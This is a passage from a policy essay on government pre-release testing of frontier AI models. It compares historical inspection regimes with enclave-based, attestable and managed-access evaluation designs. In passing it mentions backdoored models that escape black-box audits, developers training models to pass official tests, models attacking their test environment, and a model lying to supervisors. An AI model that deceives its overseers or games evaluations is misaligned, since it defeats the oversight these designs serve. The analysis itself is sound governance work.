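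The law provides for compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on a full settlement, the U.S. Code lets the agency pay up to 75% of the amount it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Suppose a company says an order cost it $4 million and the agency puts the damage at $1 million. The agency may then pay at most $750,000, and the company has to go to court for anything beyond that.

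Courts require proof of the loss, which is hard to produce for a product that had to be kept secret. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes an inventor named Constant who blamed a secrecy order for lost financing and licensing deals. A court ruled in 1980 that he could bring such a claim, but after the trial he got nothing because his evidence was too speculative. In a separate case in 1994, a court ruled that inventors can't avoid this problem by suing under the Takings Clause instead. Nestor quotes a House committee's 1980 conclusion that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

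Access leads to control here only in the narrow sense that an agency can't suppress a patent application it hasn't read. Congress gave officials the power to read applications and the power to suppress them together, first for the First World War, again for the Second, and permanently in 1951, so the second power didn't grow out of the first. Nestor connects the permanent powers to the coming peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the wartime orders and made the inventions public.

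A patent application only describes an invention, so an agency that wants the invention still has to build it, whereas a copy of a model's weights can be used immediately. Inventors also come to the government because they want a patent, while an AI company can make money from an internal model without asking the government for anything.

### Cryptography

Secrecy orders caused the most trouble when they covered encryption. In 1978 the USPTO ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep quiet about an encryption device. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the office didn't tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

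The Encryption Compendium says that the NSA tried to get Congress to limit the publication of cryptography research, and settled for a voluntary review system when that failed.

A group of nine academics and officials, including the NSA's general counsel, designed the system. It considered making the review compulsory but decided against it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. In 1981 it proposed a trial that worked like this:

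1. An author who sent a paper to a journal would send the NSA a copy at the same time.
2. The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author could ignore the result and publish anyway.

By 1982 the NSA had received about 46 papers, in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. It objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Davida, who had been a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan. He warned that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one. Critics of Executive Order 14409 say the same about the preview.

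The review of cryptography papers never became compulsory. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, declared the system a failure and called for legislation. The NSA complained that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before anyone noticed it. The agency's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 concerned the same kind of discovery, but this time it could speak to two companies instead of dozens of professors, each of whom could publish alone.

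The conditions on government funding probably constrained researchers more than the review did. From 1977, the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic work, let the NSA comment on grant proposals. In 1980 it funded Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and hold them back for up to 60 days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in a grant to his colleague Ronald Rivest and got it changed. The National Research Council's *Other Dimensions of National Cryptography Policy* (1996) lists research funding among the government's means of influence, along with procurement, technical standards and "public jawboning".

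Export law was harsher. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials used export law to restrict talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States, on the theory that a foreigner in the audience made the talk an export. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on a similar theory in his letter about Fable 5.

These controls eased in the 1990s for reasons that had little to do with the review. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption. Foreign companies were already selling it, so American exporters complained that the rules only helped their competitors. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread around the world. Researchers also sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew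 the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Leicht treats encryption as an exception because it was too hard to control, and this history supports him. The mathematics could be printed in a paper and the program copied onto a floppy disk. A frontier model is easier to control while it stays in its developer's data centre, but if its weights leaked, controlling it would be much more like trying to control PGP.

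### Atomic energy

The United States came closest to nationalizing a whole technology with atomic energy, and inspection played no part in it. The government had paid for the wartime bomb programme and owned the plants, which companies such as DuPont ran. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme and its plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made the government the only lawful owner of fissionable material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. The Act also made information about such material and about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document.

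Officials had no private atomic industry to inspect in 1946, so inspection can't have led to the government's monopoly on atomic energy. The government took control because of the bomb and the fear that another country would learn how to make one.

Eight years later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private firms build and own reactors if they had a licence from the commission and accepted inspection. The state kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. By 1954 the Soviet Union had its own atomic bombs, so the monopoly no longer kept the secret of how to make them from the United States' main enemy. President Eisenhower wanted to show the world a peaceful use of the atom, Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and American manufacturers wanted to sell them.

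Here Congress gave up state ownership, and inspection was one of its conditions for doing so. That is encouraging for people who see access as a substitute for control, but it is a single example, and Congress might have opened the industry anyway for commercial reasons.

The comparison with AI is weakest on who built the technology. In 1946 the government only had to keep what it already owned. To own OpenAI's models today, it would have to take them from a company that built them with private money, and pay for them. Uranium is also much easier to monopolize than software. The commission could weigh its stock to find out if any was missing, but a company can't detect a stolen copy of its weights by counting its files, because the originals are still there.

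### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and many people came to doubt that it could do both well. Congress split up the agency in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the late 1970s the NRC began posting inspectors permanently at power plants, and it extended this to every site after the accident at Three Mile Island.

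These resident inspectors, whom Kwon and Casper propose as a model for AI, have offices at the plant and may go almost anywhere an employee can, without giving notice. They may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and the NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The NRC publishes most of their reports. A company can dispute a finding, and it can challenge an order at a hearing before a licensing board and then in court.

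In almost half a century of stationing inspectors at nuclear plants, the federal government has never taken one over because of what an inspector saw. It owns seven working reactors through the Tennessee Valley Authority, but it built those itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still has considerable control over plants. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for about two years while the company changed its management. The NRC had resident inspectors there, but it learned about the sleeping from a tip.

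The company needed a licence to run the nuclear plant long before resident inspectors arrived, and licensing gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the power to close it. The inspectors made it easier for the NRC to see how the plant was operating, but gave it no new authority. This is a good reason to doubt that constant access must lead to government ownership. It is weaker evidence that access stays separate from control, because the NRC had both from the start.

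Inspectors can also be too lenient. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, which the NRC's resident inspectors had missed. The NRC had been ready to order an earlier shutdown to check for cracks, but it let the plant run some weeks longer. Its inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the company money. For someone worried about dangerous AI, this leniency is at least as troubling as overreach.

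The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no use for the reactors it inspects, and its inspectors couldn't take one. But an AI model that is good at hacking is useful to the National Security Agency and easy to copy.

### Bank supervision

Bank examination is the closest parallel to the secret testing that critics of the preview fear. Examiners read loan files, board minutes and internal emails, and teams of them work at the biggest banks all year. At the end of an examination, they give the bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5. A poor rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and hold up a merger. The bank may not tell its customers or the press what the examiners said. It can appeal, but mostly to the same agency, which will examine it again the next year.

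A regulator in this position rarely has to issue an order. In April 2022 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, asked the banks it supervises to report any plans involving crypto assets. Around the same time it began writing privately to some of them, about two dozen by 2023, asking them to pause such work or not to expand it. The public saw the letters only after a lawsuit backed by the crypto exchange Coinbase. In 2025, under a new administration, the FDIC stopped requiring banks to notify it in advance.

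This resembles what critics of AI previews predict, with companies disclosing their plans and officials quietly asking them to wait. The FDIC had a reason to worry, because crypto firms were collapsing in 2022, and it could probably have learned of the plans through its ordinary examinations. But it couldn't have written to a bank about a particular product without knowing the product was coming.

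The Supreme Court set one limit on this sort of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she privately told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group, but they may not threaten the companies they regulate in order to punish or suppress the group's speech.

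The ruling offers limited protection. When the case went back to the lower court, an appeals panel decided in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. The ruling also covers only threats aimed at speech. An AI developer might use it against an official who threatened to suspend a model for its political opinions. Anthropic successfully argued in San Francisco that it had faced retaliation for its public criticism. The ruling would help much less against a request to delay a model because it was too good at hacking. A threat also has to come to light before a court can act on it, and a developer whose staff can't discuss a classified test would have a hard time telling a judge what the tester had hinted.

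When American regulators take over a bank, it is almost always because the bank has failed or is about to. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, who had known about many of its weaknesses for months and had asked the bank to fix them, but hadn't insisted. The FDIC took control and sold most of the business about two weeks later. This is a difficult case for the argument that informed officials avoid drastic measures, because the supervisors' knowledge didn't prevent a seizure. However, the seizure was short and followed a procedure that every bank knew in advance.

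Bank regulators get most of their leverage from controlling licences and deposit insurance, without which few ordinary customers would keep money in a bank. No AI company depends on the government to that extent. Bank examiners also have no official use for the mortgages they inspect, whereas a government could use an unreleased AI model. In both cases, though, officials with confidential knowledge of a company have the power to cause it problems.

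### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, unlike the other inspectors, who worked for the government of the country they inspected. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check most of this. The inspectors could enter any site, interview staff and install cameras that sent pictures to Baghdad. They found and destroyed a great deal of banned material.

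The commission had few staff or instruments of its own, so it borrowed them from governments. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system and listened to the Iraqi military for three years without telling the commission. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. Their targets included the forces that guarded Saddam Hussein, and some analysts concluded that the planners had used information from the inspections.

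The United States used the weapons inspections in Iraq to learn how the regime communicated and protected itself, not to obtain nerve gas, which it had no use for. An agency that tests AI models might likewise find other information more useful than the model itself, although people who worry about testing tend to picture it stealing the model. It could learn about the company's security arrangements, the names of its researchers or its customers' queries.

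The inspectors lost their access because of this abuse. They left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States invaded in March 2003. A later American search found no stockpiles either.

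The most complete takeover in the six cases therefore happened despite the inspectors' reports. The American government had largely made up its mind, and four years without inspectors had made it easier to believe the worst. Iraq was also a defeated enemy under sanctions, unlike any American AI company. British or Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would be a closer parallel to Iraq than American inspectors would.

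### The cases compared

The table adds the preview under Executive Order 14409 for comparison.

| Case | Who inspects | Does the inspector want the product? | Are the rules public? | Can the inspected party appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | USPTO, then a defence agency | Sometimes | The law is, the list of subjects isn't | To the agency and the Commerce Secretary; to a court over money |
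| Cryptography papers | NSA | Yes | The procedure was, the reasons often weren't | To a panel, or by ignoring the NSA |
| Atomic energy, 1946–54 | Atomic Energy Commission, over its own contractors | It already owned it | The law was, most technical rules weren't | Hardly, as there were no private owners |
| Nuclear plants | NRC | No | Mostly | To a licensing board and the courts |
| Banks | Banking regulators | No | The law is, the findings aren't | Mostly inside the agency |
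| Iraq | UN staff, many on loan from governments | The US wanted other secrets | Yes | No |
| AI preview | NSA and other agencies | Yes, for hacking | The order is, the framework isn't | The order gives no right to sue |

Government agencies that wanted something from the industries they inspected tended to get it. American intelligence agencies got intercepts, and patent law lets agencies use the inventions they suppress if they pay for them. Cryptography is an exception, because the researchers were about to publish their ideas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the bank examiners had no wish to use what they inspected, and nobody accuses them of taking it.

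The bank case shows that an inspector with no stake in the outcome can still put pressure on a company. For both banks and patent applicants, much of the process is secret and the first appeal goes to the people who made the decision. At nuclear plants, where the reports are mostly public and a company can get an outside hearing, officials have used strong powers for decades without much suspicion of ulterior motives.

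The AI preview compares poorly with these cases because the NSA has an interest in the product, as it did in cryptography, and the process is secret, as in bank supervision. The professors of 1981 had a panel whose majority the NSA didn't appoint, and they could publish regardless. A developer can also decline the preview in principle, but it has seen what Lutnick's letter did to Anthropic. CAISI, which has no hacking operations of its own, would be more like the NRC, but without the licence or the public reports.

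These conclusions rest on only six cases, and four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, so many other explanations would fit equally well. The six also aren't a fair sample. Several are famous because something went wrong, and adding meat inspection or elevator safety would make takeover look even rarer. The cases can show what is possible, but not how likely it is with AI. Officials have worked inside nuclear plants for decades without the state taking over the industry, and the 1946 act gave the state ownership of a technology that nobody had inspected first. No voluntary inspection of private companies turned into state ownership in these cases, which is mildly reassuring, but only cryptography began as a voluntary inspection.

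Governments may also gain some control simply because people want inspections to work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, studied seven American systems for making companies meet security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It lists checking and enforcement as separate elements and finds that companies comply less where either is weak. Officials who are serious about security will therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for penalties once they have inspectors. The report doesn't measure whether those powers later spread to other purposes.

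Older industries could also manage without strict rules on what inspectors did with the product, because a nuclear reactor produces little besides electricity, and anyone misusing it would have to do so in front of the operators. But a tester with access to a helpful-only model could use the login meant for testing to spy, and the company's logs might be the only record of it.

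## Limiting what officials can see and keep

One way to prevent officials from misusing their access is to give them only the answer to an agreed question. If they learn that a model can break into a company's network, they can decide whether the model is safe to release, but they can't use that answer to break into a network themselves. A login to the model, a transcript of the attack or a copy of the weights would be much more useful to a spy.

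The question has to be chosen carefully. If the NSA asks whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a real email program and the answer is yes, the agency learns that the flaw exists and roughly where to look. It would learn only about the model if it asked about a simulated network that its own testers built. The agreement also has to limit the number of questions, because an official who could ask any number of them could gradually track down a flaw. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

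### Queries on the developer's own machines

In the simplest design, the model stays on the developer's servers and testers send it requests. Outside testers have already examined frontier models this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR query their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR also stated that, apart from the redactions disclosed in the report, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A government tester could make the same kind of statement to Congress or the public without revealing what was redacted.

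The developer has to trust the tester with the model's answers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model wrote. Attackers also target testers. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake.

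A government tester may hold more dangerous material. The UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks in its own research environment. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. A tester that hosts the network can record every command a model runs on it. In October 2026 the institute published an update on how it was securing such tests and what work remained.

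Officials also have to trust the developer. They can't tell from the answers whether the server is running the same model that the developer's staff use, and the developer could read their questions and train the model to pass their tests.

### Rooms where officials can look but not copy

Officials can also visit the company and work at its terminals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire, logs of every file a visitor opens, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The officials would leave with what they remembered and any notes the company had agreed to.

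A good engineer can remember a lot of what they see. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and an intelligence officer might do it on purpose. Officials, in turn, must trust the company to show them the right files.

No government is publicly known to have studied the inner workings of a frontier model in a room like this. The nearest public example at a frontier company is METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, but that was carried out by a private researcher who was testing the company's security, not reading the weights.

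### Sealed computers

A third design puts the model and the test inside a computer that neither side can look into. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

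Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree to a test, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
2. Both check the signed fingerprint to make sure the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and the scoring code.
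4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The first trial involving a frontier company took place in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. It used GPT-2 and a biology dataset with five rows, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, of which computation took 71 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial under the heading of evaluating frontier models, although GPT-2 dates from 2019.

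In 2026, Google put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave for two outside bodies to test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests in August. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing institute that used unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons. Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous, because it was one of the company's smaller models, was already on sale and fitted on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many connected chips, which Trask and colleagues list as the next step. Nobody has publicly reported an enclave test of the kind of internal model that worries officials.

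In principle, each side only has to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't conspire against it. The Gemini pilot required more trust, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the fingerprint. Google also found it too hard to rebuild the model's software from open parts, so AVERI agreed to allow some code that nobody outside Google had inspected.

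The pilot was designed to stop Google from seeing the test questions, but critics of government access worry more about what the testers might do. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, confirms that Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses. If the NSA tested a model under the same terms, it could keep every piece of attack code the model wrote, and the developer would lose the logs that might have revealed a spying operation disguised as a test. The developer could prevent this by refusing to approve any test that released more than a score.

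CAISI is studying these methods with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Developers also have their own security reason to install enclaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends the same encryption to defend against thieves who have already broken into a company's servers.

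### Proof that a stated test ran on a stated model

Officials who get only a score need to know that it is genuine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the enclave take fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test questions, and sign a statement linking all three to one overall score. The enclave would then publish the statement in a public log. Anyone who later uses the model inside another enclave could check that its fingerprint matches that of the tested model.

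The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, a compressed 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect graphics chips with enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the paper on the Gemini pilot puts the slowdown from the encryption itself at under 5%. The speed problem therefore looks solvable, but the prototype has not shown that the method works on a frontier model.

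Anyone who accepts the proof still has to trust the hardware's maker. Running the test on several makers' chips would make a score harder to fake, but it would also make leaks more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the model. Researchers have broken enclaves before, and an agency that specializes in breaking into computers is better able than most to do it again. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would remove the need to trust the chip, but for AI models such proofs are orders of magnitude slower.

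The signed statement shows which file was tested, but a developer could submit last year's model and not disclose its best internal one. To rule that out, the company's servers would have to report the fingerprint of every model that staff run. The fingerprint also changes whenever the weights do, so a model still in training would need a new test after each update, or officials would have to accept results for an older version.

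### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Diplomats faced a similar conflict when they wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. A member country that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site there. The site may have nothing to do with chemical weapons but contain military or commercial secrets. The treaty therefore allows managed access, under which the inspected country can hide what is irrelevant but must help the inspectors determine whether it violated the treaty.

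The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the annex that contains the rules. The inspection request has to specify the suspected violation. Before the inspectors enter, the site's staff can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can restrict the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. They can also limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose. This protects most of the site without letting the staff decide which part stays hidden.

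In return, a country that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, ignore clearly unrelated information, and discard any material that proves irrelevant. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes are as binding as the treaty's articles.

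An AI developer under similar rules could withhold its training methods and its customers' names. It could also refuse to let officials query an internal model, but it would then have to answer their question another way, such as through a sealed test. Officials would have a right to an answer, which a voluntary preview doesn't give them, but they would see much less than if they could log in to the model.

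These rules have had little testing. As of 2020, no country had requested a challenge inspection, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory". Chemical inspectors also have a list of substances to look for, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things an AI model might do.

### One question under each design

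Suppose officials want to know whether an internal model can take over a simulated company network without human help. They agree with the developer to run ten attempts and to count three or more successes as a "yes". The model succeeds four times.

| Design | What officials hold afterwards | What they could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Records of all ten attempts | Attack code, and the instructions and tools that worked |
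| On-site room | Approved notes and their memories | The general method, probably not the exact code |
| Sealed computer, responses released | Records of all ten attempts, which the developer can't see | The same as with queries |
| Sealed computer, score only | "4 out of 10" | Nothing technical |
| Signed proof | "4 out of 10", with fingerprints of the model and the test | Nothing technical, but a way to identify the model later |
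| Managed access | "Yes", and whatever the developer showed them to support it | Very little if the developer used a sealed test |

The sealed computer appears twice because the agreement about what leaves it matters more than the hardware. A developer that worries only about its weights could accept either version, but one that fears the NSA will use the test to collect attack code should agree to release only the score.

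Telling officials only "yes" protects secrets best, but it doesn't show them how close the result was. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still reach the threshold of three successes in ten attempts about 32% of the time, and a model with a rate of 40% would miss it about 17% of the time. An official who knows that the score was four can see that the result was fairly close and ask for another ten attempts, while one who has heard only "yes" may assume that the model succeeds every time.

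A model being tested for hacking ability may also attack the computer that is testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in a cyber evaluation. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model altered its surroundings, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the fingerprint they describe covers software as it loads, so it might miss changes the model makes later.

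### What narrow tests miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares a "black-box" audit, in which auditors only send requests and read answers, to judging a program without reading or changing its code. Such audits depend on the auditors thinking of the right requests. They are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

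For example, imagine a model that behaves dangerously in response to one request in 100,000. If testers send 10,000 random requests, the chance that they see the behaviour even once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Auditors with "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal calculations can search for inputs that cause problems instead of finding them by chance. They can also retrain a copy to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training only hides. Auditors need enough time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of one Claude model got a week.

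*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box audits. It regards them as the minimum for an informative audit, and says they show how a system would behave in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. This is a good reason to trust a "yes" on the network question, because a model that has broken into a realistic network can evidently do it. A "no" is much weaker evidence, since the testers may have given the model the wrong tools or poor instructions.

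A thorough test of a model doesn't have to expose its most sensitive details. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any procedure on a model's internals through the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Auditors can still learn details of the model's design from some internal values. A sealed computer could in principle run the same procedures and release only a conclusion.

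Both sides have to approve the code before a sealed deep test, which makes it hard for testers to change their plans when they see something odd, as good testers do. If each follow-up took 28 minutes to arrange and run, as in the 2024 trial, a hundred would take about 47 hours of joint calls. Officials might also never ask the most important question. A test of network attacks won't show that a model lies to its supervisors, but someone reading its chains of thought might notice. The chemical treaty's rule against documenting unrelated information would do harm here if it led a tester to ignore an unexpected danger.

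Officials can't search thoroughly for unknown dangers without also learning much else. Narrow tests suit known dangers with a clear threshold, such as the ability to take over a network. But searching for unknown dangers in a model that no outsider has seen before requires people with broad access, so the developer has to rely more on rules about what those people may do with their findings.

### A "yes" can still lead to an order

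None of these designs limits what a government does with the results. A signed statement that a model took over a network in four out of ten attempts would be better evidence than anything the government is known to have had when it acted against Fable 5. Officials who never had access to the model could still use the statement to demand a delay or restrict who gets the model.

An agency that learned a model was good at hacking could try to make the developer supply it under the Defense Production Act. The proof from a sealed test might make such an order easier to write, because its signed fingerprint identifies an internal model exactly. Sealed tests make it hard to take a model secretly during an inspection, but they offer little protection against a government willing to demand it openly.

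A signed score gives the developer some protection against rumours. If an official hinted to customers that a model had done far worse on a secret test than it actually did, the developer could show the customers the signed result. It could also show the result to a judge if the government exaggerated the model's danger to justify an order. The developer can do this only if the agreement lets it disclose the score. Officials could take that protection away by classifying the result.

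## Limiting what officials can do with what they learn

A sealed test can keep attack code away from officials, but they can still act on the score. To stop officials from using a finding as leverage, the law would have to specify who may see a result, what they may use it for, and what they must show before giving an order.

Critics of access fear that officials will find model abilities they want or get a written reason to act. They also fear that agencies will hire staff to work on previews and come to depend on them, and that developers will give in to officials out of fear. The table matches six designs to these risks.

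| Design | What it mainly blocks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian tester, apart from agencies that would use the model | Officials finding something to want | The other agency gets the model elsewhere |
| Use limitation with penalties | The same, plus leaks and hints | Nobody notices the breach |
| Bar on procurement consequences | A voluntary preview growing into a condition of sale | Contractors ask for it anyway |
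| Published standard with a classified annex | Fear of a secret verdict | Too much moves into the annex |
| Time-limited orders with reasons, court review and notice to Congress | A finding that justifies an open-ended suspension | Officials renew the order or use another law |
| Access shared among several bodies | One agency's account going unchallenged | More people can leak |

None of these measures does much about dependence. Dependence adds to leverage mostly where officials help choose who gets a model, so the obvious remedy is to take that choice away from them.

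### A civilian tester with a public standard

Tillipman thinks the June order gives the key decision to the wrong office. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, some of them of unreleased models, but the order lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. Tillipman also points out that the order doesn't require a developer to request this decision. The NSA could label a model as covered when its developer never volunteered, if the agency had another way to examine the model.

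She would divide the work as follows:

1. CAISI runs the public side and publishes a common method for testing models.
2. Accredited outside assessors carry out tests under those common rules, so that no single institution holds early access to every covered model.
3. The NSA describes the classified threats in a confidential annex, but doesn't control the designation.
4. The test questions, attack methods and detailed scoring stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

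The plan's value depends on what the annex keeps secret. Suppose the public rule is that a model must not be able to take over a company network without human help, and the secret annex defines "able" as succeeding in three of ten attempts. A developer would know what worried officials but not whether its own model passed. If the threshold were public and only the simulated networks were secret, the developer could test the model on its own networks and have a fair idea of whether it would pass.

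Tillipman concedes that CAISI lacks the money and the legal basis for the job. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft bill in June 2026 would have written CAISI into law and had it certify outside auditors. The bill that grew out of it would instead have a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, license evaluators. This would keep testing away from intelligence agencies, but the civilian overseer would work for the Commerce Secretary, who sends export-control letters and has the most direct power over a developer.

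### Rules on use and on purchases

American law already strictly limits how some government data can be used. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and an employee who wrongly discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. A similar rule for AI testing might let officials use a test transcript to judge a model's danger, forbid them to give it to an agency that conducts cyberattacks, and require them to report any flaw it reveals in real software to the software's maker.

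Existing law limits only some of what officials can do with what they learn. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without authority face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. Because the Act targets disclosure, an agency might not violate it by keeping a model's answers and using them in its own operations. The Supreme Court's ruling in *NRA v. Vullo* covers threats aimed at speech, so it doesn't cover most hints by officials about a bad test result.

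Two bills introduced in July 2026 would give the government new powers over dangerous models, but neither fills this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would restrict companies' incident and risk reports to officials with a specific need to know, but would not limit what those officials may do with them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would exempt companies' confidential information from public-records laws, which would keep it from journalists but not from other agencies. Both bills set penalties for developers but not for officials who misuse the information developers give them.

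Penalties would work best against misuse that leaves a trace, such as transcripts, logins or copies of weights. They would do little to stop a tester from using what he remembers, because it would be very hard to prove where he learned it.

A rule barring contracting officers from giving bidders credit for joining the preview, or marking them down for staying out, would address Tillipman's concern about procurement, although she doesn't propose one. An agency could still test the particular product it was buying.

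These would be hard to keep apart in practice, because CAISI already works for government buyers. In March it agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. The June order also tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help other agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The label therefore plays a role in how the government distributes AI before any contracting officer acts on it. Neither bill contains such a bar.

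### Orders that expire

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases on technical grounds. The Center for American Progress similarly thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants any restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. These safeguards would apply "regardless of the authority used", so they would cover an export-control letter as well as an order under a new law.

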